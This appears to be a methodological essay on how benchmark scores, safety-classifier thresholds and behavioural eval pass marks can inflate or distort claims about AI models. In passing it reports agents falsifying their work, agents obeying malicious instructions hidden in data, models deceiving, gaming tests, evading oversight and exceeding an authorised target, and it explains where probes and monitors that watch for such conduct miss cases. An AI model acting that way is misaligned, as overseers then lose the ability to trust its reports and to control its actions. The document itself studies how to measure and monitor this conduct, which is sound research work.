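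Some newer models did up to 8 points worse on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop didn't mean that a model could only repeat memorized answers.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test tended to drop more, which suggests partial memorisation. But the link was loose, and one of the most overfitted models showed little sign of having seen the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems or picked the version of a model that scored best on the benchmark. Only picking the best-scoring version is post hoc selection in the sense used here, and we can't tell from their data how much of the drop it caused.

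### Testing many variants and publishing one

The re-tests mostly measured what happens when researchers try to build better models, but a company can also use a leaderboard to choose which model to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It reported that a few large companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best, and counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4.

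The leaderboard's operators disputed the analysis. They said any developer could submit more models for testing, and that they published a score only for the model a developer released.

Private testing inflates a model's published score if that score includes the votes used to pick the model. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score among them will be about two standard errors too high. This excess disappears if the operators count only votes cast after the winner is picked. If the variants really differ, choosing among them also yields a better model, which isn't inflation. Even without inflation, a company that can test 27 variants has an advantage over one that tests a single model, because it learns much more about what voters like.

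The Ladder would offer limited protection here, since it tracks each entrant's best score separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant uses. A company that tested each variant under a separate name would be like an entrant with many accounts.

### How solid is first place?

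Even an honest score may not support the claim that a developer builds on it. In 2025, the share of papers with "state of the art" or a similar phrase in their abstracts ranged from 20% to 41% at six major AI conferences, according to Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*. The phrase usually means that a model has the best average score over several tasks. Oh took ten leaderboards and compared the top models on each in pairs, up to 20 models per leaderboard. A lead counted as fragile if the model with the better average failed any of three tests:

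- Size: its average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks.
- Consistency: it wins on more than 60% of tasks.
- Stability: reversing the order would require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

Across all 1,702 pairs, the share of fragile leads was 52%. It ranged from 39% on a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects to 75% on a forecasting benchmark scored by squared error. Scoring the same models on that benchmark by absolute error gave a share of 62%.

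Oh then varied the thresholds. On the general-knowledge test, the share of fragile leads stayed above 30% whichever single threshold changed. When the consistency threshold was lowered from 60% to 50% on all ten leaderboards, the share ranged from 35% to 75%. The overall share fell from 52% to 49%, so the headline finding that more than half of leads are fragile narrowly fails to hold, though the change is small. Oh also states that the share stays above 50% on all ten leaderboards under the most lenient thresholds, but four were already below 50% at the default settings.

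These checks are weaker than they may appear because they relax one threshold at a time, and a pair that passes the relaxed test can still fail another. On the two leaderboards with eight tasks, lowering the consistency threshold couldn't change anything, because a model must win at least five tasks to pass at either setting. The share of fragile leads depends more on how many models are compared. On the general-knowledge test, it was 53% among the top 10 models and 20% among the top 60.

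A lead can be fragile without being inflated, because a model that leads by being outstanding at three tasks may do just as well on fresh questions from those tasks. Oh's study didn't collect any fresh data, so it shows how narrow many leads are but not how many would disappear on retesting.

### What changes for safety benchmarks

The reassuring results come mostly from large test sets. In the Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy, the median public test set had 3,000 items. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) argues that there is little cause for concern about models designed without looking at the test set, because machine-learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 items. Safety benchmarks are often far smaller, and the standard error on 200 prompts is about seven times that on 10,000. Adaptive choices also inflate scores after fewer submissions when the test set is small. In the random-guessing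 attack, 20 submissions scored on 200 labels would produce about the same false accuracy, 57%, as 400 submissions scored on 4,000.

Safety developers also tend to learn more about the test set from each run than Kaggle entrants, who see only one score per submission. A developer who owns the benchmark can read every attack that got through, reword the judge's instructions to catch it, and run the same test again. A few rounds of this on a small benchmark could therefore overfit more than hundreds of leaderboard submissions, though none of these re-tests measured that.

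The finding that rankings mostly held is also less useful for safety. It helps a buyer choose between two filters, but a claim that a filter misses fewer than 2% of attacks depends on its actual miss rate. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed in first place on the new pictures, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. A filter whose miss rate rose by the same factor would let through nearly three times as many attacks, even if it still ranked first.

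## Safety classifiers: published threshold sweeps

Papers on safety classifiers often explain how their authors set the threshold, and some give results for a range of thresholds. Readers can usually tell from this how much the choice of threshold changes a claim, but they can seldom measure how much the claim was inflated by choosing the threshold after seeing the results.

### From a score to a decision

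Most safety classifiers are guard models or probes. A guard model is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and its score is usually the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe". *SEA-SafeguardBench* computes scores this way. Some commercial services return only a category such as low, medium or high, or a whole number from 0 to 7, so users have few thresholds to choose from.

A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the activations of the model it guards, which are the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini, Google's main language model. The probe gives each token (a word or part of a word) a value and combines the values into one score. This takes very little extra compute because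 Gemini has already computed the activations.

Developers mostly choose thresholds in one of four ways. They keep the default of 0.5, use the threshold with the best F1 on the test set, use the one that gives a chosen false positive rate, or choose one using separate data.

Keeping the default threshold doesn't inflate a claim, but it can be unfair to some models. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, the two guard models mentioned earlier, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their highest F1 near a threshold of 0.1. The F1 of Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model prompted to classify text, hardly changed with the threshold. Comparing all three at 0.5 would put the guard models at a disadvantage that a different threshold could remove. The researchers found the peaks on the test prompts, so the F1 at 0.1 is probably slightly too high. But the benchmark has 13,830 prompts, so a peak that far from 0.5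 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The rule for choosing a threshold can greatly change a detector's results even when its scores stay the same. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) gives an extreme example from intrusion detection, where software searches a computer system's records for signs of hackers. With a fixed cutoff of 100, one detector caught all four periods of attack and raised one false alarm. With a cutoff equal to the highest score in harmless validation data, about 5, it caught the same four but raised 38 false alarms.

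Choosing a threshold on separate data doesn't help much if the dataset is too small. When the researchers shrank another detector's validation set from 111,331 items to 500, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

### A warning from speaker verification

Bengio, Mariéthoz and Keller showed in *The Expected Performance Curve* (2005) how thresholds set on test data can mislead. An ROC curve drawn from test data includes every operating point, but a user has to fix the threshold before any new data arrive. Choosing the best point on the curve, or the point where the two error rates are equal, means tuning the threshold on the test data. Bengio and colleagues compare this to reporting a model's error on its own training data.

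The paper compares two systems that check a speaker's identity by voice. On the test data, one system's ROC curve looked better than the other's throughout. But when each system's threshold was chosen on separate validation data, as a real user would have to do, the system with the worse curve had the lower average of false acceptance and false rejection rates on the test data. A good curve only helps if the chosen threshold falls at a good point on it, and it can miss that point if the system's scores shift between data sets.

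Bengio and colleagues proposed a different curve, which they draw as follows:

1. Pick a weight α between 0 and 1 for false acceptances, leaving 1 − α for false rejections.
2. On development data, find the threshold with the lowest weighted error.
3. Apply that threshold to the test data and record the error.
4. Repeat for other values of α and plot the results.

A user could have obtained any result on this curve. But the curve doesn't isolate inflation, because the development and test data may also differ in kind. Bengio and colleagues accept that an ordinary ROC curve is fine when the data set is huge.

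### What the best F1 leaves out

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested thresholds on a complete system instead of a classifier alone. They used Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, to estimate how likely each of 970 prompts was to be harmful. They blocked any prompt that scored above the threshold before it reached Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The set contained 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless questions that sound alarming.

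Without a filter, the language model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the system answered 2.4% and refused 10.8%. (An answer here means anything that wasn't a refusal. In a sample of 40 answers to harmful prompts without the filter, 34 were actually harmful.)

The best threshold depended on what was measured. F1 for classifying prompts as harmful or harmless was highest at 0.60. For the outcomes of the whole system, F1 averaged over the two kinds of prompt was highest at 0.74.

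The lowest possible threshold always minimises harmful answers, but it also refuses the most harmless prompts. At a threshold of 0.51, the system answered 2.4% of harmful prompts and refused 10.0% of harmless ones. At 0.765, it answered 4.6% and refused 4.0%. The thresholds with the best F1 lie between these two, but a developer can't use F1 to decide whether fewer refusals justify nearly twice as many harmful answers.

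F1 also depends on the mix of prompts. A filter that blocked all 970 prompts would have an F1 of 0.85 because 74% of them are harmful. In the opening example of 10 harmful and 10 harmless prompts, the highest F1 is 0.82, at a threshold of 0.45. If there were 100 harmless prompts with the same spread of scores, F1 at that threshold would fall to 0.37, and the best threshold would be 0.71. Real users send far more harmless prompts than harmful ones, so a threshold tuned for F1 on a balanced benchmark will probably be too low to give the best F1 in use.

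Maximising F1 on an unbalanced data set can produce a useless threshold. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) studied monitors that reject an image classifier's likely mistakes. In 116 of 864 experiments, the threshold with the best F1 was so low that the monitor rejected every image it was tested on. Balancing the data fixed this, as did maximising the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity instead of F1.

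### When ROC curves cross

Comparing classifiers at the same false positive rate avoids the problems with F1, but someone still has to pick the rate. Suppose two filters have these sensitivities in the long run:

| False positive rate | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49% | 25% |
| 1% | 61% | 53% |
| 5% | 71% | 77% |
| 10% | 75% | 87% |

The figures assume that scores follow bell curves. For both filters, harmless prompts have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Filter A gives attacks an average of 3 with a standard deviation of 2.5, so some attacks score very high and others score far too low to be caught. Filter B gives them an average of 2.4 with a standard deviation of 1. The two ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of about 2.3%.

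Filter A's developer can report that A catches 8 percentage points more attacks than B at a false positive rate of 1%. Filter B's developer can report that B catches 6 points more than A at 5%. Both claims are true and would hold on new data, so neither is inflated in the sense used here. But if the developers chose these rates after seeing the results, each chose a rate at which their own filter catches more attacks.

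Choosing the rate after seeing the results inflates a claim when the difference between the filters is due to chance. Suppose both filters are as good as B and each developer tests on a limited number of prompts. At a rate fixed in advance, each filter has a 50% chance of appearing better. A developer who reports whichever of 1% and 5% looks better can show a lead about 65% of the time, and that lead tends to disappear on new data.

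A developer can work out the right false positive rate without any test results, because it depends on how the filter will be used. If people send a chatbot a million harmless requests a day, a 5% rate would wrongly block 50,000 of them and a 1% rate would block 10,000.

### What AUROC hides

AUROC avoids this choice by averaging sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. In the example, A has an AUROC of 0.87 and B has 0.96, so anyone going by AUROC would pick B, even for a service that can't tolerate more than 1% false positives. Rates below 1% are only a hundredth of the range being averaged. A classifier that caught nothing at false positive rates below 5% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.95.

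Real probes can have a high AUROC and still catch few cases at low false positive rates. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, tested a probe for falsification. The researchers replayed records of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations. The AUROC was 0.979. With a threshold calibrated to flag 2% of neutral turns (a turn is one step in an agent's work), the probe detected 56.8% of the runs in which the agent falsified something. At 1%, it detected 18.9%.

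The researchers set these thresholds using only neutral turns, so the choice shouldn't inflate the sensitivity. If they also measured the false positive rate on those turns, the true rate is probably a little higher than reported, for the reason given in the earlier calculation with 100 harmless prompts.

A bigger concern is that the false positive rate is per turn, while the sensitivity is per run. If the probe wrongly flags 1% of neutral turns and these errors are independent, a run of 20 neutral turns has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, about the same as the share of deceptive runs the probe catches. Errors within a run are probably correlated, which would lower this figure, but 1% per turn is still a much looser standard than 1% per run.

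Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if a monitor has n independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and ten chances, this is about 40%.

Gao also tested several monitors with thresholds chosen on separate calibration data. One, which combined a probe with a text classifier to detect high-stakes requests, had an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate below 5%, it caught 64.2% of those requests. It missed some of the rest because Gao chose a cautious threshold, one that gave 95% confidence of staying below the limit. The actual false alarm rate was only 0.7%.

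Another probe predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it was reading. Its AUROC was 0.922 on individual attempts. Gao then grouped the attempts into cases of ten attempts at the same task. At the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. It also raised no false alarms, so the threshold was stricter than intended.

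A monitor with a higher AUROC can perform worse at the false positive rates that matter. When Gao trained a monitor to do well at false positive rates below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold meant to give a 10% false positive rate, its sensitivity rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and its actual false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao calls this result exploratory because the test results were already known. A similar attempt for a 5% false positive rate failed, and sensitivity fell from 71.9% to 57.4%.

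AUROC also doesn't measure how precisely a user must set the threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) simulates detectors that flag images unlike those a model was trained on. Two have a perfect AUROC of 100%. Many thresholds would work well for the first, because it leaves a wide gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. The second leaves almost no gap, so a small error in the threshold would cause many mistakes.

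They proposed a measure that averages both error rates over all thresholds, which gave about 5% for the first of these detectors and 43% for the other. They acknowledge as a weakness that stretching or squeezing the scores changes the result even though the ranking of the images stays the same.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also criticise the common practice of setting a new threshold for each test data set. A deployed detector has to use one threshold for all its inputs.

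### Choosing again on separate data

Few papers report enough to estimate inflation directly. An estimate requires results from one fixed classifier, at one threshold, on both the prompts used to choose that threshold and new prompts of the same kind. Most papers give only one of these two results.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari come closest. Besides their sweeps on all 970 prompts, they used 60% of the prompts to choose a threshold at which the system refused at most 10% of the harmless ones, then tested it on the other 40%. In that test, the system refused 14.0% of the harmless prompts.

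This apparent inflation of 4 percentage points is compatible with an average inflation of less than one point, and a single split can't show much more than that. If the threshold used up the whole 10% allowance on the 150 harmless prompts in the first group, the same calculation as before gives an expected rate of 10.6% on new ones. With only about 100 harmless prompts in the test group, chance would then produce a rate of 14% or more about one time in five.

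The same split is more informative about a complicated filter. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a system with three thresholds, which blocked high-scoring prompts, allowed low-scoring ones, and checked the language model's answers to those in between. When they searched over all three thresholds on the full set, this system did slightly better than the best single threshold. With at most 4% of harmless prompts refused, it answered 3.9% of harmful prompts, against 4.6% for the simple filter. The advantage disappeared on the held-out prompts. The search had produced a version that never checked answers, and both filters answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of harmless ones.

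Chen and colleagues' rerun of *SAFETY SENTRY*, described earlier, seems to offer a cleaner estimate. Accuracy was nearly the same at the threshold from their test-set sweep (0.68) as at the one they chose on development data (0.65). Their rule, declared in advance, was to minimise the sum of two error rates: how often the guard asks a human about an action it should allow, and how often it allows an action it should ask about.

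On the test set, this sum was 10.0 percentage points at 0.68 and 9.75 in the rerun at 0.65. It would be odd for the same model to produce both results, because 0.68 was supposed to give the lowest sum on the test set. The share of harmful actions refused also changed slightly, although the threshold has no effect on refusals. The rerun therefore probably used a newly trained model, since Chen and colleagues had taken the development data out of the original training records.

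Differences between training runs could easily hide a small inflation. Chen and colleagues trained another guard with the same design, and it scored 89.46%, about 1.5 points below the main one. The rerun is good evidence that their high accuracy didn't depend on a lucky threshold, but it doesn't measure inflation to within a fraction of a point.

Chen and colleagues' thresholds for individual services are less reliable. The best threshold on the test set was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system, and they conclude that riskier services call for more caution. They may be right, but the test set had only 688 records from eight services, or 86 per service on average. In the depression studies, samples of about that size produced very different best cutoffs even when they all came from the same population.

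Kramár and colleagues separated their data more strictly. They chose thresholds on validation prompts by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which wrongly flagging ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missing attacks. They used different kinds of prompts for validation and testing so that the threshold couldn't be fitted to the test set. They also trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. One of the other 99 often did much better on the test data, so choosing by test results would have inflated the claim.

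Kramár and colleagues made an exception when they combined a probe with a full language model, which judged only the requests the probe was unsure about. They swept thresholds for this combination on the test data, and they argue that this isn't a problem because they varied only one parameter. They are mostly right, since a full sweep of one threshold inflates a result about as much as picking the best of five unrelated classifiers. But even that much inflation can change the ranking of systems that perform about equally well, and they warn that most of the combinations they compared have overlapping confidence intervals.

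### Unfamiliar prompts cost more

The losses when classifiers meet unfamiliar data are often much larger than anything these reruns suggest for threshold choice.

| Source | What changed | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognetti and Krishnamachari | Nothing but the sample of prompts | At most 10% of harmless prompts refused | 14.0% refused |
| Chen and colleagues | Actions on an email service held out of training | 91.1% accuracy | 84.9% accuracy |
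| Gao | New tasks for an AI agent | At most 10% false alarms intended | 18.7% to 20.0% |
| Kramár and colleagues, main probe | Attacks rewritten as stories | 8.6% of attacks missed | 42.5% missed |
| Kramár and colleagues, simple linear probe | Attacks inside very long inputs | 13.7% of attacks missed | 99.1% missed |

Gao's result is especially useful because the size of the chance error is known. The threshold came from 100 harmless calibration cases, and the monitor then raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless test cases. If both sets had come from the same source, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The excess is therefore due to a difference between the calibration and test tasks, and choosing the threshold more carefully on the calibration data wouldn't have prevented it.

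The linear probe failed because it averages over all the tokens in an input. An attack of a few sentences barely changes the average over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, so the score stays below a threshold chosen on short prompts. Another probe uses only the highest-scoring tokens. It missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless inputs, because a longer input has more chances to contain a high-scoring token. The main probe takes the highest average over short stretches of text. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs. Changing how the probe combines its values solved a problem that no single threshold could have solved for the linear probe.

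*SEA-SafeguardBench* recently re-tested guard models on unfamiliar prompts. Scores fell by an average of 5.7 points when the researchers translated general English prompts into South-East Asian languages. The drop ranged from less than one point for GPT-OSS 20B to 15.5 points for the smallest PolyGuard model. Threshold inflation can't explain any of these losses, because the main measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. The prompts and labels were otherwise the same, so the change of language is the likely cause.

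On English prompts asking for content that breaks local norms or taboos, the average score was 36.4 points lower than on general English prompts. This probably overstates the loss, because the researchers labelled many of these prompts as sensitive and counted them as safe, which left a smaller share of harmful ones. Random guessing gives an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the share of harmful prompts, so scores would have fallen somewhat even if the guard models had performed just as well.

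Dang and colleagues had already studied how unfamiliar threats affect the choice of threshold, using 24 monitors for image classifiers and nine threats, such as blurred pictures, new kinds of object and deliberate attacks. They chose each threshold with or without examples of the threat that the monitor would face. Thresholds chosen from ordinary images plus examples of that threat worked best. Adding examples of the eight other threats didn't make up for not knowing which threat the monitor would face. Without that knowledge, using ordinary images alone and maximising the geometric mean worked better. The study compared the methods by rank, so its results don't show how many percentage points worse the monitors performed without examples of the threat.

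The finding also applies to developers who split one benchmark into a calibration set and a test set. The split prevents inflation, but it also gives the developer examples of the same kinds of attack that the test contains. A developer who tunes a filter on half of a jailbreak collection and tests it on the other half will get a fair estimate of how it performs on that collection, but probably an overestimate of how it will perform on jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

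## Behavioural and capability evals: where the pass mark is set

A safety classifier labels one prompt or reply at a time, while an evaluation, or eval, tests the model itself. Behavioural evals measure how often a model does something it shouldn't, such as deceiving a user. Capability evals measure what it is able to do. Both produce transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did in each run. The same transcripts can give very different percentages depending on where researchers set the pass mark.

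### One set of transcripts, four failure rates

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 tasks and runs each one ten times. A second language model, the judge, reads the 1,000 transcripts and scores each from 0 to 1 for how badly the model misbehaved. Fifty transcripts score above 0.5 and 80 score above 0.3. Another 200 of the runs stopped early because of software errors, with no misbehaviour up to that point.

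| Rule | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Cutoff of 0.5, all runs | 5.0% (50 of 1,000) |
| Cutoff of 0.3, all runs | 8.0% (80 of 1,000) |
| Cutoff of 0.5, unfinished runs excluded | 6.3% (50 of 800) |
| Cutoff of 0.5, a task fails if any of its ten runs fails | 28% (28 of 100) |

A developer could defend any of these rules. Keeping the unfinished runs counts them as good behaviour, which they may not have been. Excluding them is a mistake if the errors happened mostly on easy tasks.

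Before choosing a cutoff, evaluators have to define misbehaviour for the judge and decide which tools, memory and safeguards the model has during the test. A judge that counts only completed harm will give lower scores than one that also counts attempts. Evaluators can try another cutoff in seconds, but they have to run the model again to try another test setup.

### Ten attempts at 5%

Failures add up over repeated attempts, as a monitor's false alarms do. A model that misbehaves in 5% of runs has about a 40% chance of misbehaving at least once in ten independent runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The 5% figure is relevant for someone who asks once, but the 40% figure is relevant for an attacker who can try ten times.

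The 40% figure is right only if the model is equally likely to fail on every task. If it always fails on 5 of the 100 tasks and never on the others, the failure rate over ten attempts is still 5%. If it fails 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, the rate is 33%. A developer who knows only the single-attempt rate can't work out the ten-attempt rate and has to measure it.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a reverse-engineering test. If attempts are independent, that score is consistent with an average single-attempt success rate anywhere from 70% to 99.2%.

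Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, can also change how much retrying adds while barely affecting the single-attempt rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, repeatedly sampled a model's answers to 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. As the temperature rose, the average rate of harmful answers on one attempt stayed mostly flat, except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts became much more varied. At a very low temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a prompt either works or doesn't. At a higher temperature, more prompts work occasionally, so retrying adds more.

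Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and a prompt counts as a failure if the judge flags any of 50 answers. A model that never gives a harmful answer would appear to fail on about 39% of prompts, if the mistakes are independent. Chouldechova and colleagues compared this kind of procedure with one in which a separate scorer picks the worst answer and the judge sees only that one, so the judge has only one chance per prompt to be wrong.

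### Moving the judge's cutoff

Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, tested 11 models on 1,052 invented scenarios that give a model an opportunity to deceive people, game a test or evade oversight. Each scenario has its own checklist of warning signs, and a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, marks each one as present or absent. The risk score is the weighted share of signs present, and a scenario counts as a detection if its score exceeds 0.3. If a checklist had ten equally weighted signs, a detection would require four of them, compared with two at a cutoff of 0.1 and six at a cutoff of 0.5.

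Kumarage and colleagues then varied the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05.

| Model | Detections at 0.1 | Detections at 0.3 | Detections at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| glm-5 | 48.2% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.4% | 72.7% | 49.7% |
| glm-4.7 | 89.6% | 70.5% | 51.3% |

Detection rates fell steadily for every model, but the ranking of the 11 models hardly changed. The correlation between the rankings at any two cutoffs was above 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. Kumarage and colleagues say that Qwen3-235B had the highest rate throughout, but their figures show that glm-4.7 was slightly higher at cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.5.

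glm-5 misbehaves less than glm-4.7 at cutoffs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but the size of the difference depends on the cutoff. The rate for glm-4.7 is about twice that of glm-5 at 0.1, five times at 0.3 and 18 times at 0.5. A claim that glm-5 misbehaves in 14% of scenarios also means little without the cutoff.

The ranking held when the cutoff changed, partly because the models were so far apart and partly because every rate came from the same transcripts and the same judge. A different judge could still reorder the models, and Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one judge introduces that judge's biases.

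Kumarage and colleagues give several reasons for choosing a cutoff of 0.3. One is that it means roughly 30% of the signs are present, which they could have decided before running anything. Another is that 0.3 gives the widest gap between the best and worst models, 58 percentage points, which they could only have known from the results. But the standard error of that gap is under 2 points, so picking the widest of nine closely related gaps can't have inflated it much. They also acknowledge that the scores have no natural dividing line, so any cutoff is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

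A second cutoff in the study has no effect. Besides counting scenarios with any warning sign, Kumarage and colleagues counted those with a "critical" sign, defined as one with a weight of at least 0.7. But 0.7 is the lowest weight on their scale, given to weak or ambiguous signs, so every sign is critical by this definition. The two rates therefore had to be identical, as they were for all 11 models, yet Kumarage and colleagues take the match as evidence that the misbehaviour was substantive.

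The figures for glm-5 are also inconsistent. Only 25.8% of its scenarios had any warning sign, but 48.2% reportedly scored above 0.1, which requires at least one. Similarly, 5% of its scores were around 0.71 or higher, but only 2.9% reportedly exceeded 0.5. The two sets of figures probably come from different scores, perhaps because each scenario has one checklist for the model's answer and another for its reasoning. The general pattern is believable, but the exact rates at 0.1 and 0.5 need checking.

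### When two rates can be compared

Comparisons are much less reliable when the rates come from different studies. Chouldechova and colleagues ask when it makes sense to compare attack success rates, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a judge counts as successful. In their opening medical example, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one, so the new treatment may well be better. If the 65% had survived for two years and the 40% for three, nobody would accept the comparison, however many patients took part.

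They argue that AI studies often make this second kind of comparison, and they set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, concerns the quantities that the two rates estimate. Each quantity depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the test covers, what resources the attacker has, and how the researchers combine several attempts into one result. A best-of-50 rate for one model and a single-attempt rate for another estimate different things, just as two-year and three-year survival rates do.

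The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately measure its quantity. The judge stands in for an expert deciding whether an answer breaks the rules. A judge that is too lenient with one model's style of answer can create a false difference between models, and more data won't remove it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also separates the judge's accuracy from the number of attempts and how to combine them.

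An eval can define unsafe behaviour exactly and still fail to measure safety. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that someone could define unsafe behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that definition perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

These conditions help readers assess company claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. These figures are comparable only if Astra's safeguards were off too. The number of runs also matters, because zero failures in 100 runs would be consistent with a true rate as high as 3.6%, by the formula given earlier for harmless answers. But chance can't plausibly explain a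 drop from 48% to 0% unless there were very few runs.

### Strict pass marks and sudden jumps

A strict pass mark can also make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model passes only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right 60% of the time, it passes 0.6% of the time. At 80% per step it passes 11% of the time, and at 95% it passes 60%. Someone who follows only the pass rate would think the model had suddenly gone from being unable to do the task to being able to do it.

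Around 2022, researchers reported many sudden jumps in performance as language models grew, and called them emergent abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. According to the summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found mostly smooth improvement when they plotted the same results with continuous measures, though they accepted that some jumps could be real.

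Later work has found jumps that remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice tests with the probability the model gave to the right answer, and then with the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities. By all three measures, performance began to improve only once the model's training loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a certain point.

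*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied models that differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task, their results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly, even when a continuous error measure replaced exact-match scoring. So although all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump in results, a jump doesn't prove that the scoring caused it.

If a developer testing for dangerous capabilities records only whether a model completes a whole ten-step attack, success rates will stay near zero until shortly before the model becomes a threat. Recording how many steps the model completes gives more warning.

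The pass mark also matters when the result is a length of time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model starts to fail at it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

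A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which takes two halvings, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours. If a second model has the same 50% horizon but its odds are multiplied by only 1.5 with each halving, its 80% horizon is about an hour and a half. Only the first model would be much use for an afternoon's unsupervised work.

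The right success rate to require depends on the purpose. An employer who can't check the results needs a high one, perhaps well above 80%. Even the 50% horizon may understate the danger from an attacker who can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January and revised its estimates for many models, mostly within the earlier margins of error. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost all of it. The set is probably too easy to measure the strongest models released since then at the 50% success mark.

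### One model, two test setups

The setup can change a score more than the choice of cutoff. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways the organisers test models. The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also uses the developer's memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

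*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, but the score is too high to have come from the standard one.

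Neither score is inflated, since both would probably be about the same on similar games. The standard setup measures how models compare under identical conditions, and the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its users have. But the ranking here also depends on the setup, unlike the rankings in Kumarage and colleagues' study. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard setup and loses by 2 on the adapted one.

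Comparisons over time can go wrong in the same way. ARC Prize's list shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September in the same column, but the first score comes from the standard setup and the second from the adapted one. On the standard setup, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

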